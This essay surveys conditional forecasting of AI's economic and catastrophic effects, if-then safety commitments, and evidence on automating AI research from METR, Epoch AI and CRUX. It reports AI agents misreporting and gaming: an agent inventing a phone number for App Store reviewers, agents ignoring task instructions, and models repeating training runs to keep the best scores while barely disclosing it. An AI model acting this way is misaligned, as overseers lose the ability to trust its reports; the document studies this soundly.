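*P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A)*

Ben and Chloe both think high unemployment is unlikely, but their conditional forecasts differ. If AI learned to do most office work next year, Ben would raise his forecast to 50% and agree with Anna, while Chloe would stay at 6%. Anna could therefore persuade Ben with evidence about AI capabilities, but she would need evidence about how economies respond to AI to persuade Chloe.

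### What economists expect at three levels of AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. Senior and North American economists responded less often than others, so the researchers gave more weight to the answers of those who did.

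Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
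- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios didn't specify how quickly AI would be adopted, so respondents could combine very capable AI with slow adoption. The British scenarios don't allow that combination.

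On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast the economy in each scenario and gave an overall forecast that accounted for all their uncertainty. The table shows their median answers for 2050.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
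| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Workers' share of output | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Median household income | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. In the slow scenario, they expected it to fall only to 59.2%, because of ageing and other trends unrelated to AI. The difference equals roughly 10 million workers.

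These changes would be large but not unprecedented. The American economy grew about as fast after the Second World War, and a similar share of adults worked before women entered the workforce in large numbers. The AI experts expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, 5.3% a year by 2050, and the superforecasters expected 4.0%. No group's median came near the 30% some researchers have discussed.

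The economists' forecasts were close to the normal-technology view. Even assuming that AI would outdo people at most tasks by 2030, they expected growth of only 3.5% two decades later. Their written reasons included shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, and the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts towards past values.

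### How much of the disagreement is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, which measures their spread as the average squared distance from the mean.

They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters of economic growth in 2030.

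| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Each is also unsure about growth within a scenario, typically by 0.9 percentage points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise. Overall, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects 2.8%. Pooling both forecasters and both scenarios gives a total variance of 6.05, which has four parts:

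- **A and B disagree about which scenario is coming.** To isolate this, the method gives both forecasters the same growth figures, the pooled averages of 7.6% for rapid progress and 2.24% otherwise. (The 7.6% is closer to A's figure because A gives rapid progress four times B's probability.) A's odds then imply growth of 4.38% and B's imply 2.78%. Each is about 0.8 points from the midpoint, which squares to about 0.65, or 11% of the total.
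- **They disagree about what would follow.** A expects more growth than B if progress is rapid and slightly less if it isn't. This contributes 0.19, or 3%.
- **Neither knows which scenario is coming.** Growth differs so much between the scenarios that this contributes 4.74, or 78%.
- **Neither is sure what would follow.** This contributes 0.47, or 8%.

Cunningham would be right about A and B, whose disagreement is mostly about AI. The real forecasts look very different.

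| Share of variance | A and B | Economists: growth, 2030 | Economists: share of adults in the workforce, 2050 | AI experts: share of adults in the workforce, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about which scenario is coming | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Disagreement about what would follow | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario is coming | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
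| Uncertainty about what would follow | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |

Economists' disagreement about how much growth each scenario would produce in 2030 accounts for more than fifty times as much variance as their disagreement about which scenario will occur. Their uncertainty about their own forecasts is larger than either source of disagreement.

The economists disagreed widely about AI, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But their median growth forecasts for 2030 ranged only from 2.0% in the slow scenario to 3.3% in the rapid one, so the scenario they expected had little effect on how much growth they expected. If they had thought rapid progress would bring 8% growth, the same disagreement about AI would have mattered much more to their growth forecasts.

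The method also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so it wrongly counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about what would follow. This can't explain much of the result, though. Even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and 2.0% growth, and the other half of moderate progress and 2.6% growth, their disagreement would account for only about 4% of the total variance.

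A more serious limit is that the rapid scenario is open-ended. One respondent might picture AI slightly better than the best people and another might picture superintelligence. The method would then record their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because respondents' written reasons showed that they read the scenarios in broadly similar ways. The researchers also capped growth at 10% in this analysis, although a quarter of the AI experts expected at least that much in 2050 if progress was rapid. The finding is therefore better evidence about economists than about the dispute between Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor.

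Groups with similar forecasts also favored different policies. The public's overall forecasts for growth and work were close to the economists', but 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of the economists.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting such forecasts repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

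On questions that let experts express uncertainty, 51% of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median forecast was that people would use generative AI in 18% of American working hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. The typical expert's own range, from a low guess to a high one, was 9% to 28%, almost as wide as the spread between experts. Public debate tends to hide this uncertainty because people defend their best guess, though many would consider their opponent's guess quite possible.

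Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups, but individuals within each group differed widely. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged". The similarity between groups counts against the idea that people's forecasts simply reflect who employs them, although only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited.

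The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happened, they expected it by 2050.

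The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it does not mean that experts think AGI is more likely than not by then. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and would not reach 50% until between 2050 and 2065.

Experts' ratings of AI's likely impact rose slightly over nine months, by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters' rose by 0.39. Some of the panel's forecasts of AI's abilities went out of date much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the problems on a hard coding test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, but the experts had still expected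 it to take five years.

Forecasts of what would follow seem more durable. In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the 10% in the original sample. But the two groups expected almost the same growth in 2030 under that scenario, 3.0% and 3.3%. The groups contained different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. It does show that conditional forecasts have a practical advantage, because someone who now considers rapid progress much more likely can give the rapid scenario more weight without making new forecasts of what would follow from it.

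### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The expert panel considered this scenario in May and June 2026.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
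| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow one.

If opponents accepted these figures, much of their disagreement about speed would matter less. Suppose one person gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. Leaving out the moderate scenario for simplicity, they would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8% and 6.8% respectively. Their estimates of that risk would differ by only four points despite the 50-point gap on AI progress, and both would probably want governments to take the danger seriously.

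A conditional forecast describes what people expect to find alongside slow progress, which isn't the same as what slow progress would cause. Progress might be slow because governments had agreed on strict safety rules, or because a war had destroyed the factories that make AI chips, and those two worlds would not be equally safe. The forecasts therefore do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

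In their written reasons, the more and less worried experts agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

### When the wording decides the answer

Conditional forecasts work only if everyone knows what would count as meeting the condition. The panel's survey asked experts what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. The average expert answered 23%, but the panel's first report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed out the error.

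The difference can change the number. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Their answer should be 26%. Someone else who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25%. The two answers are nearly the same, though only the first person thinks rapid progress might happen.

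The institute reasonably chose this wording because it can count votes in 2030, but would struggle to score a forecast about whether progress had really been rapid. However, on one of the 18 questions, some respondents answered the simpler question by mistake, so it is unclear exactly what the 23% means. The economic survey did ask for probabilities, though it also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose.

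The forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, went wrong in a different way. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Ten months later, OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

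However, the question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had accepted the solution, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication before it can do so. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave a "yes" by 2027 only a 2% chance because somebody would have had to propose a solution by the end of 2025. His forecast will almost certainly prove right, even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Anyone who used it to predict when AI would be this good at mathematics would have been badly misled.

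Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the median, mainly because Demis Hassabis had said DeepMind might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland thought others might have gone lower because of the fine print. An expert who expected a solution by 2028 but a long wait for Clay's approval could sensibly have said 20%, since the institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The panel's forecasts therefore don't show exactly how much the experts underestimated AI.

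Other forecasters underestimated it under different rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) counted a solution only if AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal published it. As late as June 2026, the median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

A government action also fell just outside the wording of a question put to the panel. The median expert in the 2026 catastrophe survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

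### Conditional trees

Forecasters can rarely learn much from a single condition about an event as distant as human extinction by 2100, so the same institute has tried linking several conditions into a conditional tree. Whoever builds the tree starts with the distant event and asks which earlier development would most change someone's forecast of it. Each possible answer starts a branch, and the next question is conditional on everything earlier on that branch having happened.

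Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI systems will seize control of important computers by 2030. They give a 30% chance that governments would fail to respond to this, and a 25% chance of extinction if both happen. This sequence adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 1.5%, to their overall forecast of extinction. An opponent can say which of the three numbers they think is wrong. The person doesn't have to treat the events as independent, because the second and third estimates assume that the earlier events have happened.

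For *Conditional Trees* (2024), Tegan McCaslin and colleagues at the institute produced 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction by AI. The questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

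That large improvement suggests that the questions people most enjoy forecasting have little to do with why they disagree about extinction. But the group had only eight people, and they were predicting their own reactions to hypothetical news, which people do unreliably. The 2023 experiment also showed that an informative question does not always bring opponents closer.

### From forecasts to commitments

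An if-then commitment turns a conditional claim into a promise that a company or government will put a stated safeguard in place if AI reaches a stated level of ability. In September 2023, the research group now called METR proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies" of this kind, and Anthropic published the first. Bengio, Hinton and other researchers then called on all the major companies to make if-then commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

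Holden Karnofsky made the general case for if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment before he joined Anthropic. His main example is an AI that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, if a model can do this, its developer must prevent users from easily getting such help and must delay the release if the protection isn't ready.

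Sceptics can accept an if-then commitment because they expect to give up little. If AI never acquires the ability that triggers it, the company only has to pay for some tests. People who are worried get a safeguard planned in advance, which is better than one improvised during a crisis. The two sides don't have to agree on whether or when AI will acquire the ability.

The parties to an if-then commitment do have to agree on what would follow if AI gained the capability in question. Ben, in the example about unemployment, doubts that AI will learn to do most office work but thinks the consequences would be serious if it did, so he could support a promise to fund large-scale retraining in that case. Chloe would see no point in the promise, because she expects people to keep their jobs anyway. Karger and colleagues found that economists' disagreements resemble the one between Anna and Chloe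 more than the one between Anna and Ben, so if-then commitments may be hard to agree on for jobs and growth. Such commitments suit weapons better, since almost everyone thinks it would be terrible if novices could build them.

Critics object that the triggers are too vague. "Can help a novice make a weapon" does not specify which weapon, how much help or how often the novice must succeed. The company usually decides whether its own model has met the condition, and it loses money if it decides that the model has. More precise wording would leave less room for excuses, but a precise rule can miss events it was meant to cover, much as the panel's question did not cover the American restriction on Anthropic's models.

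Triggers can also come too late, because a test can only detect an ability that a model already has. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a promise to start building it after the test leaves a year without protection. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in May 2025 with its new model, Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had crossed its threshold for helping to make biological and similar weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stronger protections.

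### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, roughly a doubling of the pace, is met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

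Acting on an expectation is a good answer to the complaint that these commitments take effect too late. If AI is about to speed up its own development, a company that waits for proof could have its next model before the safeguards are ready. In its statement, Anthropic declared a trigger met before it had to, and at least it did so publicly.

But triggering the commitment on an expectation reopens the argument it was meant to avoid. A sceptic who believed AI wouldn't double the pace of research might have agreed to safeguards if it did. Anthropic has now declared the condition met because of a forecast that the sceptic doesn't share and outsiders can't check. Anthropic's motives are also hard to judge, since the prospect of much faster progress could attract investors as well as alarm regulators. It does have some incentive to be accurate, because investors can sue over misleading statements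 in such a filing.

Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate of a doubling, but it also considered a much smaller speed-up plausible and used a different starting point from Anthropic's policy. A numerical threshold can still be vague if nobody can measure the number well, so readers could disagree about whether the company had already observed the speed-up.

The action a company promises to take matters at least as much as the trigger. Anthropic's original policy promised not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were in place. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, arguing that stopping would help nobody while its competitors continued. So the announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold did not mean that it would stop training. A weaker promise is easier for sceptics to accept, but it gives worried people less of what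 they wanted from the commitment.

One way to repair the bargain would be to require different steps when a company expects a speed-up than when one is observed. A company that expected to cross a threshold would have to take steps that are easy to carry out and reverse, such as briefing governments and giving outside testers access to its models. More disruptive steps, such as pausing training, would wait until someone independent had measured the change. People would then get some warning of a real speed-up, and a false alarm would do little harm. The arrangement would fail if progress sped up so fast that the measurement came too late to be useful, as many people who hold the rapid-transformation view expect.

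## Shared indicators and jointly run tests

A commitment that takes effect at a measured speed-up requires a measurement both sides accept. People also need such a measurement if they hope to learn from events which picture of AI's future is right. An indicator is most useful to both camps if they agree on it before the results come in, expect different results, and get the answer while people can still act on it.

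### What should change someone's mind

Suppose a reader thinks the rapid-transformation view and the normal-technology view are equally likely to be right. Supporters of the rapid view give AI a 70% chance of passing a certain test by 2028, and supporters of the normal view give it 10%. The reader can combine these figures with a standard rule of probability, Bayes' theorem:

*New odds on the rapid view = old odds × (chance of the result on the rapid view / chance on the normal view)*

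If AI passes, the reader multiplies the odds by seven and goes from 50% to 87.5%. If it fails, the reader multiplies them by 30/90 and drops to 25%. But if the camps had given 95% and 90%, a pass would take the reader only from 50% to 51%. A test that everyone expects AI to pass is almost useless as an indicator, however impressive the pass looks. The camps also have to give their figures beforehand, because afterwards either could claim to have expected the result.

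METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a 2025 pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight experts on AI forecasting to look for results that would bring people's views closer together. They asked participants whether the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. Training a model with twice the computing power, using methods that need half as much to get the same result, counts as a fourfold increase. The pace would have tripled if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

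The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI outdid people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the figures would rise to 20.5% and 18%, closing most of the gap almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their estimates. Both groups said they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027.

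Month-long research would settle only part of the dispute, however. The survey also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median estimates were below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' were above 18%. Even a tenfold acceleration of AI progress would not close that gap. All these figures are uncertain because the survey had only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

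### What the Georgetown workshop proposed to measure

Participants in the CSET workshop doubted that new data would settle the argument in advance, but they still wanted much better data. Toner and colleagues published 14 indicators of AI research automation, chosen from a longer list that the participants had ranked. Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, is a co-author, and Kapoor contributed to the discussion, so neither camp can dismiss the list as the other side's work.

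| Group | Indicator | Easy to collect now | Especially valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Completing tasks that take people a long time | Yes | Yes |
| | Completing messy tasks | | Yes |
| | Learning new facts and skills while working | | Yes |
| Research tasks | Software and hardware engineering | Yes | |
| | Running experiments | Yes | |
| | Coming up with ideas | | |
| | Setting strategy and leading a research programme | | |
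| Inside companies | How they divide their research spending | | |
| | Whom they hire and lay off | | |
| | Size and difficulty of the tasks they hand to AI | | Yes |
| | Which tasks their research involves | | |
| | Gap between their internal and public models | Yes | |
| | Pace of research progress | Yes | Yes |
| | Researchers' own impressions | Yes | Yes |

The four research tasks are ordered from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Since a warning that comes only when AI can do the hardest task might be too late, Toner and her colleagues suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from each task to the next. If AI took three years to get from engineering to experiments and one year from experiments to ideas, people would have some idea of when to expect it to reach the last task. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for either of the two hardest tasks. A realistic one would need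 a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which companies keep secret. Any public material may already be in a model's training data.

Outsiders can test any model they can access for broad abilities and performance on research tasks. METR's measure of task length is the best established of these tests, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that such abilities were also getting harder to measure. Outsiders mostly depend on companies to disclose the seven internal signs, which include two of the three indicators that are both easy to collect and especially valuable. These signs reflect what companies do with AI, but they tend to come later than test results. For example, a company will usually lay off engineers some time after AI has learned to do their work.

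Companies publish some of this information. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes previously unreleased internal data. But companies decide what to publish, and they may choose figures that attract investors. Toner and her colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure, with detailed figures for the government and general ones for the public. They also report that participants with government experience said companies already share a good deal informally, and worried that strict legal duties could give company lawyers more say and end this sharing.

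Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for the effects of automation as well as its extent. They want to know whether it speeds up AI's abilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still supervise research as it accelerates. Three of their measures are:

- The capital share of research spending, meaning how much goes on things like computing power instead of staff.
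- How researchers divide their time.
- Incidents in which AI subverts the people or checks supervising it.

Each measure can have more than one explanation. The capital share would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. Researchers who spend less time coding and more time checking AI's work may be supervising it well or struggling to keep up. Most of the records are available only to the companies, so Chan and colleagues want both the companies and independent organisations to start tracking these measures, with support from governments.

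The subversion count could be useful to both camps, even though it would not show which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on human control of AI, and Kokotajlo's group expects that control to fail, so both have reason to want an early count of its failures.

### CRUX and the App Store

In the CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, including Narayanan and Toner, give AI agents long, messy real-world tasks. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do.

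Benchmarks overstate AI models' ability because they include only tasks with exact instructions and automatic marking. Companies can use the same instructions and marking to train their models, so the models become especially good at whatever benchmarks can measure. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work. For example, the people who maintain the software would reject many of the repairs that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench.

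Benchmarks understate an agent's ability when it fails for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. They understate it too by leaving out expensive tasks, since running a $20,000 task hundreds of times would cost too much. They also report average performance, while people who want early warning need to know the best an agent can do with plenty of money and a little help.

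For the first CRUX test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was deliberately easy. The agent also had to sign the app digitally, put a privacy policy on a web page, fill in Apple's forms and get through the company's review. It succeeded after two errors, one of which required a person to step in. It forgot where the right login details were stored, and it invented a phone number for the reviewers.

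The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and almost all the rest went on the agent checking whether Apple had replied. Because the same $1,000 could pay for about 40 submissions, the researchers warned Apple about automated spam a month before they published.

This result is an early warning, as Kapoor and colleagues intended, but it gives little reason to favor one camp over the other. People in both camps could have expected an agent to manage a simple app in 2026. The invented phone number is also consistent with both views, since one camp worries about deceptive AI and the other about unreliable AI.

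### AI attempts at unpublished research

A second CRUX test addressed the dispute much more directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its usual data. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who had spent months on each question graded the results.

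Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the two papers scored two and one out of six overall, and the graders were confident that both deserved rejection.

The agents' logs show what went wrong:

- They proposed sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human researchers, then tested them on tiny or artificial datasets.
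- They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
- They left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.
- They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

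A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, reproduced nearly all of these failures.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But anonymous peer review, the usual alternative, is not very reliable either. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. A company could also submit many AI-written papers anonymously and announce only the acceptances.

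The design suits the wider argument because it copies a process that many forecasts of rapid transformation rely on, in which researchers hand whole projects to agents and use whatever comes back. The test would have been even better if people who make those forecasts had helped run it. Kapoor and colleagues describe CRUX's members as having a range of expectations about AI, but Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Alexander are not among the 17, nor among the 24 people who wrote the July paper. Kokotajlo's group could reasonably say that it would have chosen different software or allowed more time. If the group had approved the design and predicted the grades, it would have had much weaker grounds for objecting to the result.

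### A doubling at Anthropic and a failed invention

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed seems to conflict with an earlier result. A month before, the research group Epoch AI found that two leading models could not invent a training method nearly as good as one that people had recently developed.

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied the company's unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The main measure was an internal index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

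That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models brings the figure down to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the drop. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the improvement since then look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to keep the higher figure.

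A doubling of overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than two, as Cotra calculates. Progress comes from computing power and better methods. If each contributed half of it before, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally:

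*Speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work × speed-up in computing power for experiments)*

With no extra computing power, researchers must work nine times as fast to achieve a threefold speed-up in methods. Allowing for a smaller effect from AI, Cotra estimates that they must work four to nine times as fast. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

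Both camps can use her arithmetic. People who expect an explosion can point out that AI has already made researchers ten times as fast, while those who expect bottlenecks can point out that this speedup only doubled progress. The staff reports are also weak support for the figure. METR (2026) had said in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at estimating such things.

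Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access. Epoch AI compared their work with a human method from 2026 in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method.

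On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much the method slowed training and excluded improvements outside the rules. Even that 15% seemed to come from existing methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them. People would have to check all such work, which would take up some of the time AI saves.

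Both findings can be true. METR studied Anthropic, where people choose the direction and AI does much of the work, while Epoch AI tested models working without people. Anthropic also had stronger models than the ones Epoch AI tested. But each camp can explain all the evidence in its own terms.

| Result | If AI research is about to take off | If people remain the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| METR: improvement on well-specified tasks doubles in speed | AI already speeds up its own development, and each gain will bring the next | AI has sped up the easily specified part of the work, and the gain will level off |
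| Epoch AI: the best model gets 15% of the human method's gain | Newer models already exist, and those of a year ago would have done far worse | AI cannot yet invent, judge and honestly report research without people |
| CRUX: two papers rejected | AI has mastered the engineering, and judgement will follow | AI has mastered the engineering, and judgement is the hard part |

Owen and Bye give some support to both columns, concluding that AI is far from automating AI research but that progress has been exceptionally fast. In another Epoch AI test, reported in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models tried tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

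In the 2025 pilot survey, superforecasters thought that success at month-long open-ended research would make a threefold acceleration in progress more than twice as likely, though still improbable. A year later, METR found a twofold acceleration while public models were still failing at research questions that take people weeks or months. Though smaller than the acceleration in the survey, this suggests that progress can speed up considerably before AI passes that test, and that the test would come too late to serve as a first warning.

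### Who had said what would change their mind

Some people had committed to predictions in advance, mostly those who expect rapid change. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled thinking that very fast progress in 2025 might mean that by August, AI would succeed half the time at METR's coding tasks that take a person eight hours. He acknowledged that this had not happened. The length of task AI could handle had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was only about 50% faster. Greenblatt then guessed too low. Mowshowitz reports that he expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

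Because Kokotajlo's group had published probabilities, everyone could see that METR's finding surprised it. But the group had also changed how it interpreted its favourite indicator, the length of task an AI can handle. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that he had cut his estimate of the task length needed to replace programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought that perhaps no particular length would work as a threshold, and they preferred to track how much AI speeds up programmers.

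People should revise a threshold they no longer believe in, so this is not dishonest. But a sceptic who had accepted three years as a fair test would now find that the other side considered one year enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that self-improving AI would count against their view, but "self-improving" is too vague to test against METR's figure. It could describe anything from today's doubling to a company with no human researchers.

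A second study of Anthropic in late 2027 could be a much better test if the two camps prepared for it now. METR should find a pace well above twice the old one if each gain in speed brings the next, but still close to twice if people remain the bottleneck. Each camp could write down the chance it gives to a pace above, say, three times the old one, and both could agree on the index, the starting date and which companies' models to include. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on those choices, so without agreement each camp could pick the answer it wanted.

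Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's researchers during 2027, so a study at the end of the year could come too late. Shorter studies every three months would give earlier but noisier results.

### When measures become targets

When a measure matters to investors or regulators, companies have a reason to improve their scores instead of what the scores are meant to measure. CRUX's researchers make this complaint about benchmarks, but their own tests have the same weakness. If publishing apps became a famous test, companies could train models to publish apps.

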